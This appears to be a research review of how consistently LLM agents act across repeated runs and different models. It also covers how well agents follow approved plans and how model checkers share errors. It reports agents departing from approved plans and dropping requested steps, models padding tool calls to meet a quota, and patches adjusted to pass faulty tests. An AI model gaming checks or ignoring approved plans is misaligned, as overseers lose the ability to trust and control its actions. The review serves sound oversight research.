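Yagubyan and Mehta both found that agents were more accurate on tasks they handled consistently. In Yagubyan's tests, agents were correct 90% of the time when their tool sequences had a similarity of at least 0.90 and 61% of the time otherwise. In Mehta's, models were correct on 82% to 87% of questions where ten runs produced at most two distinct sequences, and on 41% to 65% where the runs produced four or more.

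Difficulty explains some of this, since a hard question can make an agent both inconsistent and wrong. Mehta sorted the questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. Among the easy ones, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent questions shrank from 45 percentage points to 17 for Gemini and disappeared for Claude. On the hard ones, models often settled on a single wrong answer. Models were consistent on hard questions in 61 cases, and the grader marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in different words, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", leaving about 36 consistent mistakes.

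Khatchadourian found no link between consistency and accuracy. Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation was −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31, so the data are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. Accuracy was also strangely low. Half of the 50 transaction alerts should have been dismissed, so a program that dismissed every alert would have been right more often than four of the six models in the table. On the data errors, a program that always chose the automatic fix would have beaten every model tested. Either the models were very bad at this work or their instructions didn't match the answer key, so the results are a poor guide to how accuracy and consistency relate in a competent agent.

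The findings are compatible. Mehta asks whether an agent is more often right on the questions where its runs agree, while Khatchadourian asks whether agents that are more consistent overall are also more accurate overall. The first can be true without the second. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, was perfectly consistent on the alerts largely because it chose "investigate" for 76% of them, regardless of their content.

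*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that a single agent succeeds more often on the tasks it handles more consistently. The study ran three models ten times on each task in three simulated environments, and the pattern held in all nine combinations of model and environment. It was strong for household chores and weak for online shopping. Nearly all shopping runs follow the same path of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying, so an agent that buys the wrong item every time can look very consistent.

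AUROC, a common measure of how well such a signal predicts success, is how often a task the agent solved has a higher consistency score than one it failed. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0.5 for a coin toss. Mehta's best measures reached 0.62 to 0.78, depending on the model. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared several measures across five models and four sets of tasks and found none that worked everywhere. One of their better measures fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on telecom support, where the model succeeded on only 11% of tasks. When an agent nearly always fails, agreement between its runs mostly means they failed in the same way.

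Operators could still use agreement as a filter. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the models, to 87% or 88%, but 38% to 46% of the questions went unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point. Taking a majority vote instead added at most two points for any model. A shop that wanted to filter refunds this way would have to do the extra runs in a simulation, because each live run could send money.

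The filter cannot catch mistakes that an agent repeats on every run, and these made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. Claude was more consistent and more accurate than Llama, but an auditor who relied on rerunning cases to find mistakes would have missed a larger share of Claude's errors.

### Do more capable models vary less?

In Mehta's tests, the two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, also varied least. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4.1, was the most consistent model in Yagubyan's tests, though its lead over most of the others was within the margin of error.

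Small models seem more repeatable than large ones in Khatchadourian's results, but the two groups ran under different conditions. The small models ran on a local machine with a fixed seed, while the large ones ran on their providers' servers, where batching can change the output. The way a provider serves a model can produce a large gap in repeatability by itself. In Khatchadourian's earlier tests without tools, IBM's Granite 3 8B was in the fully repeatable group when it ran locally, but in a group that repeated 50% to 90% of its decisions when it ran on IBM's cloud.

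The number of runs, on the other hand, favoured the large models. Khatchadourian generally ran the local models eight times per case and the others three times, and counted a case as consistent only if every run agreed. An agent that gives its usual decision 90% of the time will do so in all three runs in 73% of cases, but in all eight in only 43%. Because the run counts and serving conditions differed, we can't tell from the table whether size makes an agent less repeatable.

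Success rates are also a poor guide to consistency. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, analysed 9,191 runs on software tasks. They described each run by 12 features, such as its length and its share of edits and errors, trained a model to predict success from them, and compared runs by which features drove the prediction. GPT-4o solved 25% of its tasks and scored 0.81 for consistency across tasks, while an agent based on Llama 405B solved 26% and scored 0.07. This gap disappeared when they compared the 12 features directly, so it depends on the method. The Llama agents also shared a harness, so the difference may not come from the model.

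A more useful result for auditors is that an agent can be fairly consistent when it repeats one task and much less so across different tasks. The three Llama agents scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on repeats of the same task but below 0.09 across tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.8 on both. For an agent of the first kind, an auditor who had studied many runs of the lamp complaint would have learned little about how it handles a late delivery. (Different models also favour different strategies on the same task.)

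### Where runs diverge

Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences happened within the first two steps, and recommends a monitor that compares an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run. The short tasks help explain this figure. Even the hard ones averaged only about three calls, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. The recommendation assumes that early divergence is a sign of trouble, which Yagubyan did not test separately.

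Mehta tested whether early agreement between runs predicts a correct answer, with mixed results. Llama's runs diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, and it answered 72% of those correctly, against 86% of the rest. But across the four models, agreement at the second step predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Bouchard and Chauhan found that agreement on the first action was also nearly useless in customer service, because an agent's first action there is usually a message to the customer.

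Ma and colleagues suggest why early differences can be harmless. In one household task, ten runs of the same agent all put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five began by looking around the room and five went straight to the first countertop. All ten later reached the second countertop and took the same actions from there on. A step-by-step comparison would misalign these later actions, because some runs reached the second countertop sooner than others. Ma and colleagues instead merge equivalent situations from different runs and compare what the agent did in each merged situation. They judge equivalence by the state of the environment and what the agent has already learned or done.

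Applied to the refund runs, this method shows that the important difference comes after the first two calls. At the start, two runs fetch the order and one reads the policy, so one of the three pairs of runs agrees. After two calls, all three runs have read both, and if it doesn't matter which they read first, they are in the same situation. A then refunds 80 dollars, B refunds 95 and C escalates, so no pair agrees. A monitor that checked the first two calls against run A would have passed B, which may have overpaid, and flagged C, which may have been the only correct run.

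### Does variation in arguments matter?

Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign because argument consistency had no significant correlation with success (0.12). Many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. But the scoring would have missed many of the differences that matter. When the task was to tell Alice that a meeting had moved to 3pm the next day, the main checks on the email were that its address began with "alice@" and its text contained "3pm". An email that gave the wrong day would have passed. For one of the vague tasks, the scoring accepted any call to the calendar tool.

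Ma and colleagues got a different result in their own environments. On average, argument consistency predicted success better than tool-sequence similarity, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.67. Their own measure had an average AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.79 when they ignored arguments. The drop was largest in the household tasks, where about half of all steps were "go to" and the agent's real choice was where to go. Ignoring arguments slightly improved the prediction in an environment with around 200 distinct functions, where the function names described most of what the agent was doing.

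How much the arguments matter therefore depends on how the operator designed the tools. Mehta also tested coding agents whose only tool was a command line. Every action they take has the same tool name, so two runs of equal length would have perfect tool-sequence similarity even if one fixed a bug and the other deleted the project. The refund agent is in between, because its tool names distinguish a refund from an escalation but not a refund of 80 dollars from one of 9,500.

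The amount and the recipient may be all that matters to an auditor. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the airline agents' runs against four kinds of rule, including those on identity checks and unauthorised changes. The most common violation was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund, which a comparison of tool names would miss. Averaging over all arguments is not much better, because a reworded message then counts as much as a different bank account. The shop would do better to score fields separately, with an exact match for the order number, amount and recipient, and a looser comparison for message text.

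### Few runs and short tasks

Most of these figures come from three to ten runs per case, which is enough to detect frequent variation but not rare variation. Khatchadourian notes that eight identical runs out of eight are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 63%. If an agent departs from its usual decision on 5% of runs, all eight runs will show the usual decision about 66% of the time, and all three runs in a smaller sample will do so about 86% of the time. Small samples also distort comparisons between models. When Mehta ranked the four models by a single run per question, 29% of the rankings differed from the ranking based on all runs.

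The models tested are also no longer the newest. Those in Yagubyan's and Khatchadourian's studies date mostly from 2024 and 2025. The newest large models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Over the two years of models in that study, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. This is a reason not to assume that those later models are much more consistent, though the study did not test them.

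Plans probably vary more on longer tasks. In Mehta's question-answering tests, which took about five steps, questions that needed more steps produced more distinct sequences of actions in all four models. Mehta also ran the same models five times on each of 50 coding tasks. Gemini averaged 82 steps, and the number of steps typically varied by 47% of the mean from run to run. Two runs of that length will rarely have the same sequence, so the number of distinct sequences will usually equal the number of runs and won't show how much the runs differ.

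Comparing outcomes avoids this problem. Bouchard and Chauhan used a second language model to classify pairs of complete runs by whether they had achieved the same thing. They checked its labels against the state of the database for 1,365 pairs. The model correctly labelled 93% of the equivalent pairs, but 12% of the pairs it labelled equivalent were not.

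## How differently do different models plan the same task?

Different models approach the same task in recognisably different ways, even when they succeed equally often. Researchers have measured these differences far less than how consistent each model is across repeated runs. Most studies compare averages, such as the number of steps a model takes, and hardly any compare one model's plan directly with another's. Models differ less in their final answers than in how they reach them, and models from rival companies often make the same mistakes.

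### Two questions about consistency

Suppose the shop tries two models on the lamp complaint, and one refunds 80 dollars on every run while the other escalates on every run. Both get perfect self-consistency scores even though they never choose the same action, so an auditor can't use those scores to measure how much two models differ.

*Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) scores each of three models on how similar its outputs are to one another, across 190 pairs of outputs in each of six scenarios. The scores differ significantly, which means that some models produce more consistent outputs than others. They don't show whether Claude and GPT-4.1 prescribed different exercises.

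*Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (2026) describes a system that directly compares plans from four models, using one plan from each. To compare two plans, the system finds the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both, ignoring any steps in between, and divides the length of that series by the length of the longer plan. By this measure, runs A and C of the refund agent score 0.33. Both runs look up the order and check the policy, but in the opposite sequence, so only one of those steps counts.

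The closest answer for tool-using agents comes from *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which scored 18 models on how closely their tool use resembled that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tasks such as checking a customer's identity and changing an order. Scores differed much more between models than between repeated runs of one model. However, each score averages over many tasks, which cancels out much of the run-to-run variation, so the contrast may be weaker on any single task. The paper is mainly about distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs and the resulting agents come to behave alike.

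### Thirty research plans from each model

Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, studied plans written before execution. Their agent reads a description of a physics experiment, searches the literature, and writes a research plan that lists possible physical explanations of the data and methods for testing them. The researchers generated 30 plans for each of two experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6, then repeated this with Claude Fable 5.

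They scored the overlap between two plans with the F1 measure. If one plan has $a$ items, the other has $b$, and they share $c$ of them, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{a + b}$$

Two identical plans score 1, and two plans that share nothing score 0. The table gives the average over all pairs of plans from the same model.

| Items compared | Sonnet 4.6, diamond experiment | Fable 5, diamond experiment | Sonnet 4.6, silicon carbide experiment | Fable 5, silicon carbide experiment |
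|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical explanations | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Analysis methods | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Papers consulted | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

These figures show that the two models were about equally repeatable, and that the choice of experiment mattered more than the choice of model for the explanations they proposed. They do not measure how much Sonnet's plans differed from Fable's, which Kleidermacher and colleagues describe only qualitatively. Fable usually listed more explanations, methods and fallback strategies, but rarely proposed anything that Sonnet had not also proposed in some run.

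If so, the two models' plans would differ mainly in length. A plan with six methods and a plan with those six plus three more have an F1 of 0.8. Someone approving the longer plan would accept more computing time but few new kinds of analysis. Comparing two models from one company is a weak test, though, because plans from different developers' models could differ more.

Most of the variation came from the planning. When the researchers kept the plan fixed and repeated the analysis 35 times, the middle half of the estimates for each physical quantity spanned less than 1.8% of the median with Sonnet and less than 1.5% with Fable.

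### Similar success by different routes

The best evidence on trajectories comes from coding. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) ran 38 models through one harness and analysed about 154,000 trajectories. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but they divided their work differently. Opus wrote its own small tests from early on, did most of its editing in the middle, and spent most of its late steps running the project's existing tests. Gemini relied on its own tests almost throughout and ran the existing ones only at the end.

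Gupta and colleagues also tracked how much of a known correct fix was in the code at each point. They counted a run as backtracking when it had less of the fix than at its best earlier point. Gemini's backtracking peaked at about three times the level of Opus's, though even at that peak it had lost less than 5% of the fix on average. Backtracking can help. In one run, Gemini deliberately undid a change, found a second bug as a result, and then solved the task. An auditor whose idea of a normal run came from Opus might have flagged that trace as a malfunction.

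The harness differed slightly between models. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls encouraged them to test their ideas, but on the same prompt Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached 50. The researchers therefore worded the instruction differently for those models and adapted some tools. These adaptations may account for part of the difference between models. The empty calls also show operators that an instruction that works on one model can produce useless or misleading activity on another.

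Mehta gave four models the same command-line harness and found a nearly eightfold spread in the average length of their runs on SWE-bench:

| Model | Average steps per run | Typical variation in steps, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.9 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8 | 47% |

On the short HotpotQA questions, the same models averaged between 4.2 and 5.4 steps, so a test on simple tasks would not have shown the spread. A 30-step limit would be generous for GPT-5 but would cut off a typical Claude or Gemini run. Length is also a poor guide to repeatability, since Claude's runs were about twice as long as Llama's and varied much less. Unlike Opus and Gemini in the previous comparison, these models had different success rates. On a subset of ten tasks, Claude solved 58%, GPT-5 32% and Llama 4%, so some of the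 shorter runs may have stopped too soon.

Models also differ in how they deal with uncertainty. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models on a game in which they had to collect keys and find an exit on a grid they could only partly see. GPT-5 mini used many of its early moves to pay for information about the map. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models did this less and relied more on moving around. Qwen3 interacted with unfamiliar tiles by trial and error and won only one of 150 games. On the largest grid, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 won about equally often (30% and 26% of 50 games), but GPT-5 mini's wins took 42 steps on average, while GPT-5.2's took 85.

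*Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek et al., 2026) describes how model families differed in their approach to ten text-based puzzles, each with several solutions. GPT models tended to retry variants of one idea after a failure. Claude models had many ideas that relied on the same underlying mechanism, and Llama models explored widely but learned less from failures. In one puzzle, where a crowd of zombies blocks a laboratory door, GPT-5.4 used a fire extinguisher, a solvent and a pistol directly on the crowd, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspected a gown, a rag and a mask without ever combining them into a disguise. The paper illustrates these styles with selected excerpts, so the styles are useful descriptions but not measurements.

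In a much larger study, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the model's contribution to agent behavior. They sampled 27,803 public trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses and statistically subtracted the average effects of task and harness. Of 318 features of the agents' actions and language, 79 were stable within a task, consistent across tasks, and different between models. Because these 79 were selected partly for differing between models, their differences are less informative than the fact that three quarters of the features failed at least one of the tests.

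One of the traits they derived from these features, which they call planfulness, bears directly on auditing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 scored highest, and high-scoring models state what they will do next at almost every step. GPT-5.1 and o3 were among the lowest. Low-scoring models often act without stating a plan, or plan once at the start and then run long batches of commands. A company that switched from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.1 might find that its reviewers had far fewer stated intentions to compare with the agent's actions. Asking a model about its habits is no substitute for observing them, because models' answers to a personality questionnaire were largely unrelated to their behaviour.

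These differences are large enough to identify a model. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier identified which of 14 models was driving a web-browsing agent from its actions on the page, with an average F1 score of up to 0.96. The paper describes this as a security risk, because an attacker who knows the model can choose attacks that work on it. With labelled traces from each model in its own harness, an operator could use the same technique to detect that a provider had swapped the model.

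### The same model on two servers

The same model can behave differently depending on where it runs. Granite 3 8B, for example, was less repeatable on IBM's cloud. Khatchadourian placed the cloud version in a group that repeated 73% of its decisions on average, but the group also includes a Llama model, so 73% is not Granite's own score. Khatchadourian estimates that validating a model in that group takes 1.8 times as many test cases as validating a fully repeatable one.

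The route to a model does not always matter. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), GPT-4o accessed directly and GPT-4o accessed through an intermediary agreed about as closely as two calls to the same provider (0.106 against 0.101 on the paper's scale of excess agreement). But the serving set-up can affect whether an agent succeeds. Gupta and colleagues found that server speed, memory and time limits each moved scores on a set of command-line tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points. An operator therefore has to test the model through the service it will use.

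### Where models converge

Models look much more alike when researchers compare their ideas or answers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) collected 24,480 research hypotheses from 12 models, with ten samples for each combination of model, source paper and task. It measured how similar the hypotheses were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For new hypotheses in materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 between samples from the same model and 0.64 between samples from different providers' models. In biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Some of this similarity comes from the shared topic, since each comparison used hypotheses about the same source paper, but this applies equally to same-model and different-provider pairs.

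*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* similarly found that GPT-5.4 had an excess agreement of 0.272 with itself and 0.203 with Claude Opus 5, while two human readers had 0.040 with each other.

Models can reach similar answers through different trajectories. Opus and Gemini solved the same share of coding tasks but took different steps, and two refund agents could both pay 80 dollars after consulting different records. An auditor who compares only final decisions may therefore conclude that two models are interchangeable when their traces would need different checks.

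### Using one model to check another

Operators often have a second model review an agent's plan or work. This helps most when the two models make different mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same ones. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were individually accurate or shared a developer or base architecture. Choosing a reviewer from another developer should help, but some of that benefit may be lost as both models become more accurate.

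The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose the refund agent and its checker each misjudge 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, both are wrong on

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.21 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9% of cases. The checker still catches about 71% of the agent's mistakes, but with independent errors it would have caught 90%.

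The correlation of 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured it across ten models acting as judges of other systems' work. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$ gives the same result:

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

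Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above $1/\rho$, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

A different type of checker may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, grade work against a rubric. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training may explain this overlap, but the study couldn't rule out other causes, such as rubrics that didn't state the conventions human graders followed.

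Shared errors are a particular problem for systems that treat agreement as a sign of quality. The robot planner with four models favours the plan most similar to the others, and adjusts for each model's reputation, which is how similar its past plans were to the others' on average. If three models share a mistake and the fourth is right, the system will tend to choose one of the three flawed plans and give the fourth model's plans less weight next time.

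Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points to a check for contradictions, which needs no trusted answers. If a checker accepts both that the refund policy covers delivery and that it does not, at least one of its judgments is wrong. This check would not expose a misreading that the checker applies consistently. Ordinary code that calculates the refund amount from the policy's rules would not share the models' errors, though its programmer could still misread the policy.

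### When the model version changes

A new version of a model can behave differently enough to invalidate earlier tests. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models tended to plan more (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and to analyse their latest observations somewhat less before acting (−0.24). These trends are modest and combine models from many developers, but behaviour also changed within individual model families. The Claude models from 4.0 to 4.5 were among the most likely to narrate their own checking, with phrases such as "let me check", while Claude Opus 4.8 was among the least likely. A monitor that searched for such phrases could stop working after an upgrade even if the agent checked just as much as before.

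An approval or baseline should therefore name the model version, harness and serving arrangement that the operator tested. A change to any of them should count as an audit event, meaning that the operator records the change, repeats the relevant tests and decides whether the earlier approval still holds. The operator also has to watch for changes that the provider does not announce.

The comparison should allow for ordinary variation between runs. The shop could run its test complaints several times on both the old and new versions, and compare the decision and the amount. If two runs of either version agree with each other 85% of the time, but an old run and a new run agree only 60% of the time, the agent's behaviour has changed. This can happen even though the new version is as consistent from run to run as the old one. If old and new runs also agree about 85% of the time, the test has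 found no overall change.

A serious change in a few cases can still have little effect on the average. If the new version behaves differently only on complaints about delivery charges, and these make up 2% of the tests, overall agreement will fall by at most two percentage points. The shop should therefore compare the results case by case while the provider still offers the old version. Any difference is worth investigating, but it may not be a fault, since the new version may be correcting a mistake that the old one made every time.

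## What does approving a plan in advance guarantee?

Approving a plan guarantees little unless software enforces it. An agent that receives the approved plan as text may skip steps, add others or write a new plan. Software can instead execute exactly what the approver accepted, but then the agent can't adjust if the facts differ from what the plan assumed. Approval also depends on the approver noticing what is wrong, and in two large studies reviewers approved most of the flawed plans or dangerous commands they saw.

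### What the approver accepts

An approver may be accepting an exact list of tool calls, an outline of the work, or limits within which the agent can improvise. Suppose a manager at the shop had approved one of these before the three runs on the broken lamp:

| Approved in advance | Run A: refunds 80 dollars | Run B: refunds 95 dollars | Run C: escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact list: fetch order A173, check the policy, refund 80 dollars | Allowed | Blocked at the refund | Blocked at the first call |
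| Outline: fetch the order, check the policy, refund the customer if the policy allows it | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Limits: any lookup or escalation, and one refund of up to 100 dollars after a policy check | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

It is unclear whether Run C follows the outline, because it reads the policy before the order and then escalates, a step the outline doesn't mention. A manager might think this a sensible way to handle a doubtful claim, but a program that compared the steps one by one would reject it.

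The exact list gives the manager the most certainty, but the shop would have to let the agent fetch the order and read the policy before the manager could approve a sum. That works when the early steps are harmless lookups. In longer tasks, where each step depends on the result of the last, the user can usually approve only an outline or limits. Limits cap the damage, but the agent can still make a wrong decision within them. For example, if the policy doesn't cover delivery, run B overpays by 15 dollars and stays within its limit.

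Products also differ in how much information they show the approver. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Abstract plans and previews of file changes give more information, but products mostly use them for approving whole plans and file edits. Someone approving a single command may therefore know exactly what will run without knowing why. A plan shows the approver the purpose but not the exact actions.

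### Do agents follow the plans they state?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures the plan-execution gap most directly. Three models wrote plans and then carried them out in a generic ReAct loop, where the model chose each action as it went. The model had the plan in its input but didn't have to follow it.

A program then compared each plan with the trajectory. It removed any text that didn't describe an action, then matched each remaining step to the agent's actions by intended action and object. A run preserved its plan only if every step that the program could score had a match, in the planned order. Extra actions between steps were allowed. In one household task, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, but the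 run still preserved the plan.

| Share of runs that preserved the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. Agents preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they preserved 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If DeepSeek were equally likely to miss each step, its results for the shorter plans would imply a rate of about 23% for plans of six or seven steps, close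 to the 21% observed. The other two models' rates fell faster than this assumption predicts. Each run also had a limit of 24 actions, so some agents may have run out before finishing a long plan.

The percentages are rough, because it is often hard to say whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 of them, a kappa of only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program's kappa with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. An approver who accepts a loosely worded plan can expect similar disputes about whether the agent followed it.

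The rule also allows extra actions, so an agent that issued the approved refund and then a second one would still count as having preserved its plan.

### What enforcing a plan gains

Oota and colleagues also built four executors that control the order of work instead of leaving it to the model. The table shows how often DeepSeek succeeded on ALFWorld with each:

| How the agent used its plan | Success rate |
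|---|---|
| No plan | 44% |
| Plan supplied as text to the generic loop | 48% |
| Fixed plan, no revision | 56% |
| Rest of the plan revised as results come in | 63% |
| Plan split into subgoals for separate workers | 84% |
| Several plans tried, best run kept | 92% |

On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 36% with the generic loop to 44% with subgoals, its best result there.

An approver would not want the executors with the largest gains. The 92% result came from running about three complete plans per task, each from a reset environment, and having a model choose the best run. A shop can't use this method for refunds because it can't reset everything after each one. An executor that revises its plan as it goes may finish with steps that nobody approved, even if it carries them out in the right order.

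The fixed plan is closest to what an approver expects. It did at least as well as the generic loop with a plan in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so holding an agent to its plan usually did not lower its success rate compared with only showing it the plan. The clearest exception was DeepSeek on WebArena, where success fell from 47% to 37%. Enforcing the plan also did not ensure that the agent finished it. On ALFWorld, the fixed executor completed every planned step on only 54% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model. If a manager approves a plan to cancel an order and then place a corrected one, an agent that stops after the first step leaves the customer with no order.

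### Do agents follow plans that people give them?

An agent that departs from its own plan might still follow one from its developers. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a coding harness whose standing instructions include a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers ran four models under eight settings, including the standard plan, no plan, and versions with a phase removed, added or moved.

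They scored compliance as the geometric mean of three numbers:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

$PPC$ is the share of planned phases that occurred, and $POC$ is the share that first occurred in the right relative order. $PPF$ is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases either planned or carried out, so it falls when the agent does kinds of work outside the plan. If the shop's outline has three phases (fetch the order, check the policy, refund), run C completes two of them, gets one in order, and adds an escalation, so it scores $(\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{4})^{1/3} \approx 0.55$. Runs A and B both score 1, and so would a run that refunded the customer twice.

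Compliance varied by model. Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, followed the phases in order but added a lot of other work. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. When the researchers told the agents to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. When they removed the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small still carried out that phase in many runs.

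Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Compliance with the plan clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so reminders may help mainly by keeping an agent on its task.

Liu and colleagues found that all four models solved fewer problems without the standard plan, but that a plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have caught. The result is less clear for DeepSeek-R1, which made malformed tool calls in 349 cases when the plan omitted reproduction. An approver who deletes a test that looks redundant may therefore make the work worse. However, agents solved a few problems only without the standard plan. When they had the plan, they wrote a faulty reproduction test, as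 instructed, and then kept changing the patch to pass it.

Random variation does not explain these results. The researchers ran the standard plan three times and repeated their analysis on the problems that had the same outcome each time. The compliance scores hardly changed. But on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower on average.

### Accepted plans in current coding tools

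The models in Liu and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also depart from plans. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports departures by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sixteen developers each reviewed plans for two new features of a bookmark manager, using the coding tool's own plan mode for one and Waypoint, a review tool the researchers built, for the other. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help.

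The researchers checked whether agents fulfilled the requests that developers had added to the plans. In the ordinary plan mode, the agents fulfilled 11 of 18. Six of the seven unfulfilled requests concerned tests, final checks or working in stages. In the seventh, the developer had asked for a shared piece of code so that the agent would not have to edit 83 places separately. The agent created the shared code, used it in one place, and edited the rest separately across 34 files.

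With Waypoint, the agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests. Waypoint gives each phase specific completion criteria and has the agent record evidence of meeting them, but it does not stop the agent from departing from the plan. The two groups of requests differed in content, so the comparison is only suggestive. Every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, including one that omitted the planned web and mobile changes. Someone who checked only those tests would have wrongly concluded that the agents had done everything the developers approved.

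### What can change after approval

Even an agent that is trying to follow the plan may do something different from what the approver saw. One reason is that the harness may have the model generate the action again after approval. Suppose the manager approves an $80 refund and the harness tells the model to continue. The model then writes a new call to `issue_refund`, which may be for $95, for the same reasons that runs differ. A whole plan can also change if the agent rewrites it after a tool fails or the harness shortens the history.

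In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined runtimes, the software on which developers build agents. They found that after an action was approved, other code or a stored history could still change what executed in four of the eight runtimes where they could measure this. Some approvals also name only a tool or a session instead of the exact arguments. A manager who approves `issue_refund` in general has approved a refund of 80 dollars as well as one of 95 dollars.

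The other reason is that circumstances can change while a request waits. The shop may edit its policy, or an employee may refund the customer by phone. In the second case, the agent could execute the exact call the manager approved and still pay the customer twice. The risk grows with the delay, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses it tested wait for an answer with no time limit. It recommends withdrawing an agent's open requests when the agent is stopped, so that nobody can later approve an action from an abandoned run.

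A plan may also rest on a false assumption from the beginning. One of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its wiki. Waypoint therefore requires the agent to list its assumptions and say which it has checked.

### Ways to make approval binding

The strictest remedy is to execute the approved tool call itself. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools, that stores the exact call, generates the approval request from it, and executes only the stored call. The agent cannot change the call after approval, and each approval works only once. European payment rules similarly tie the code that a customer enters to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid.

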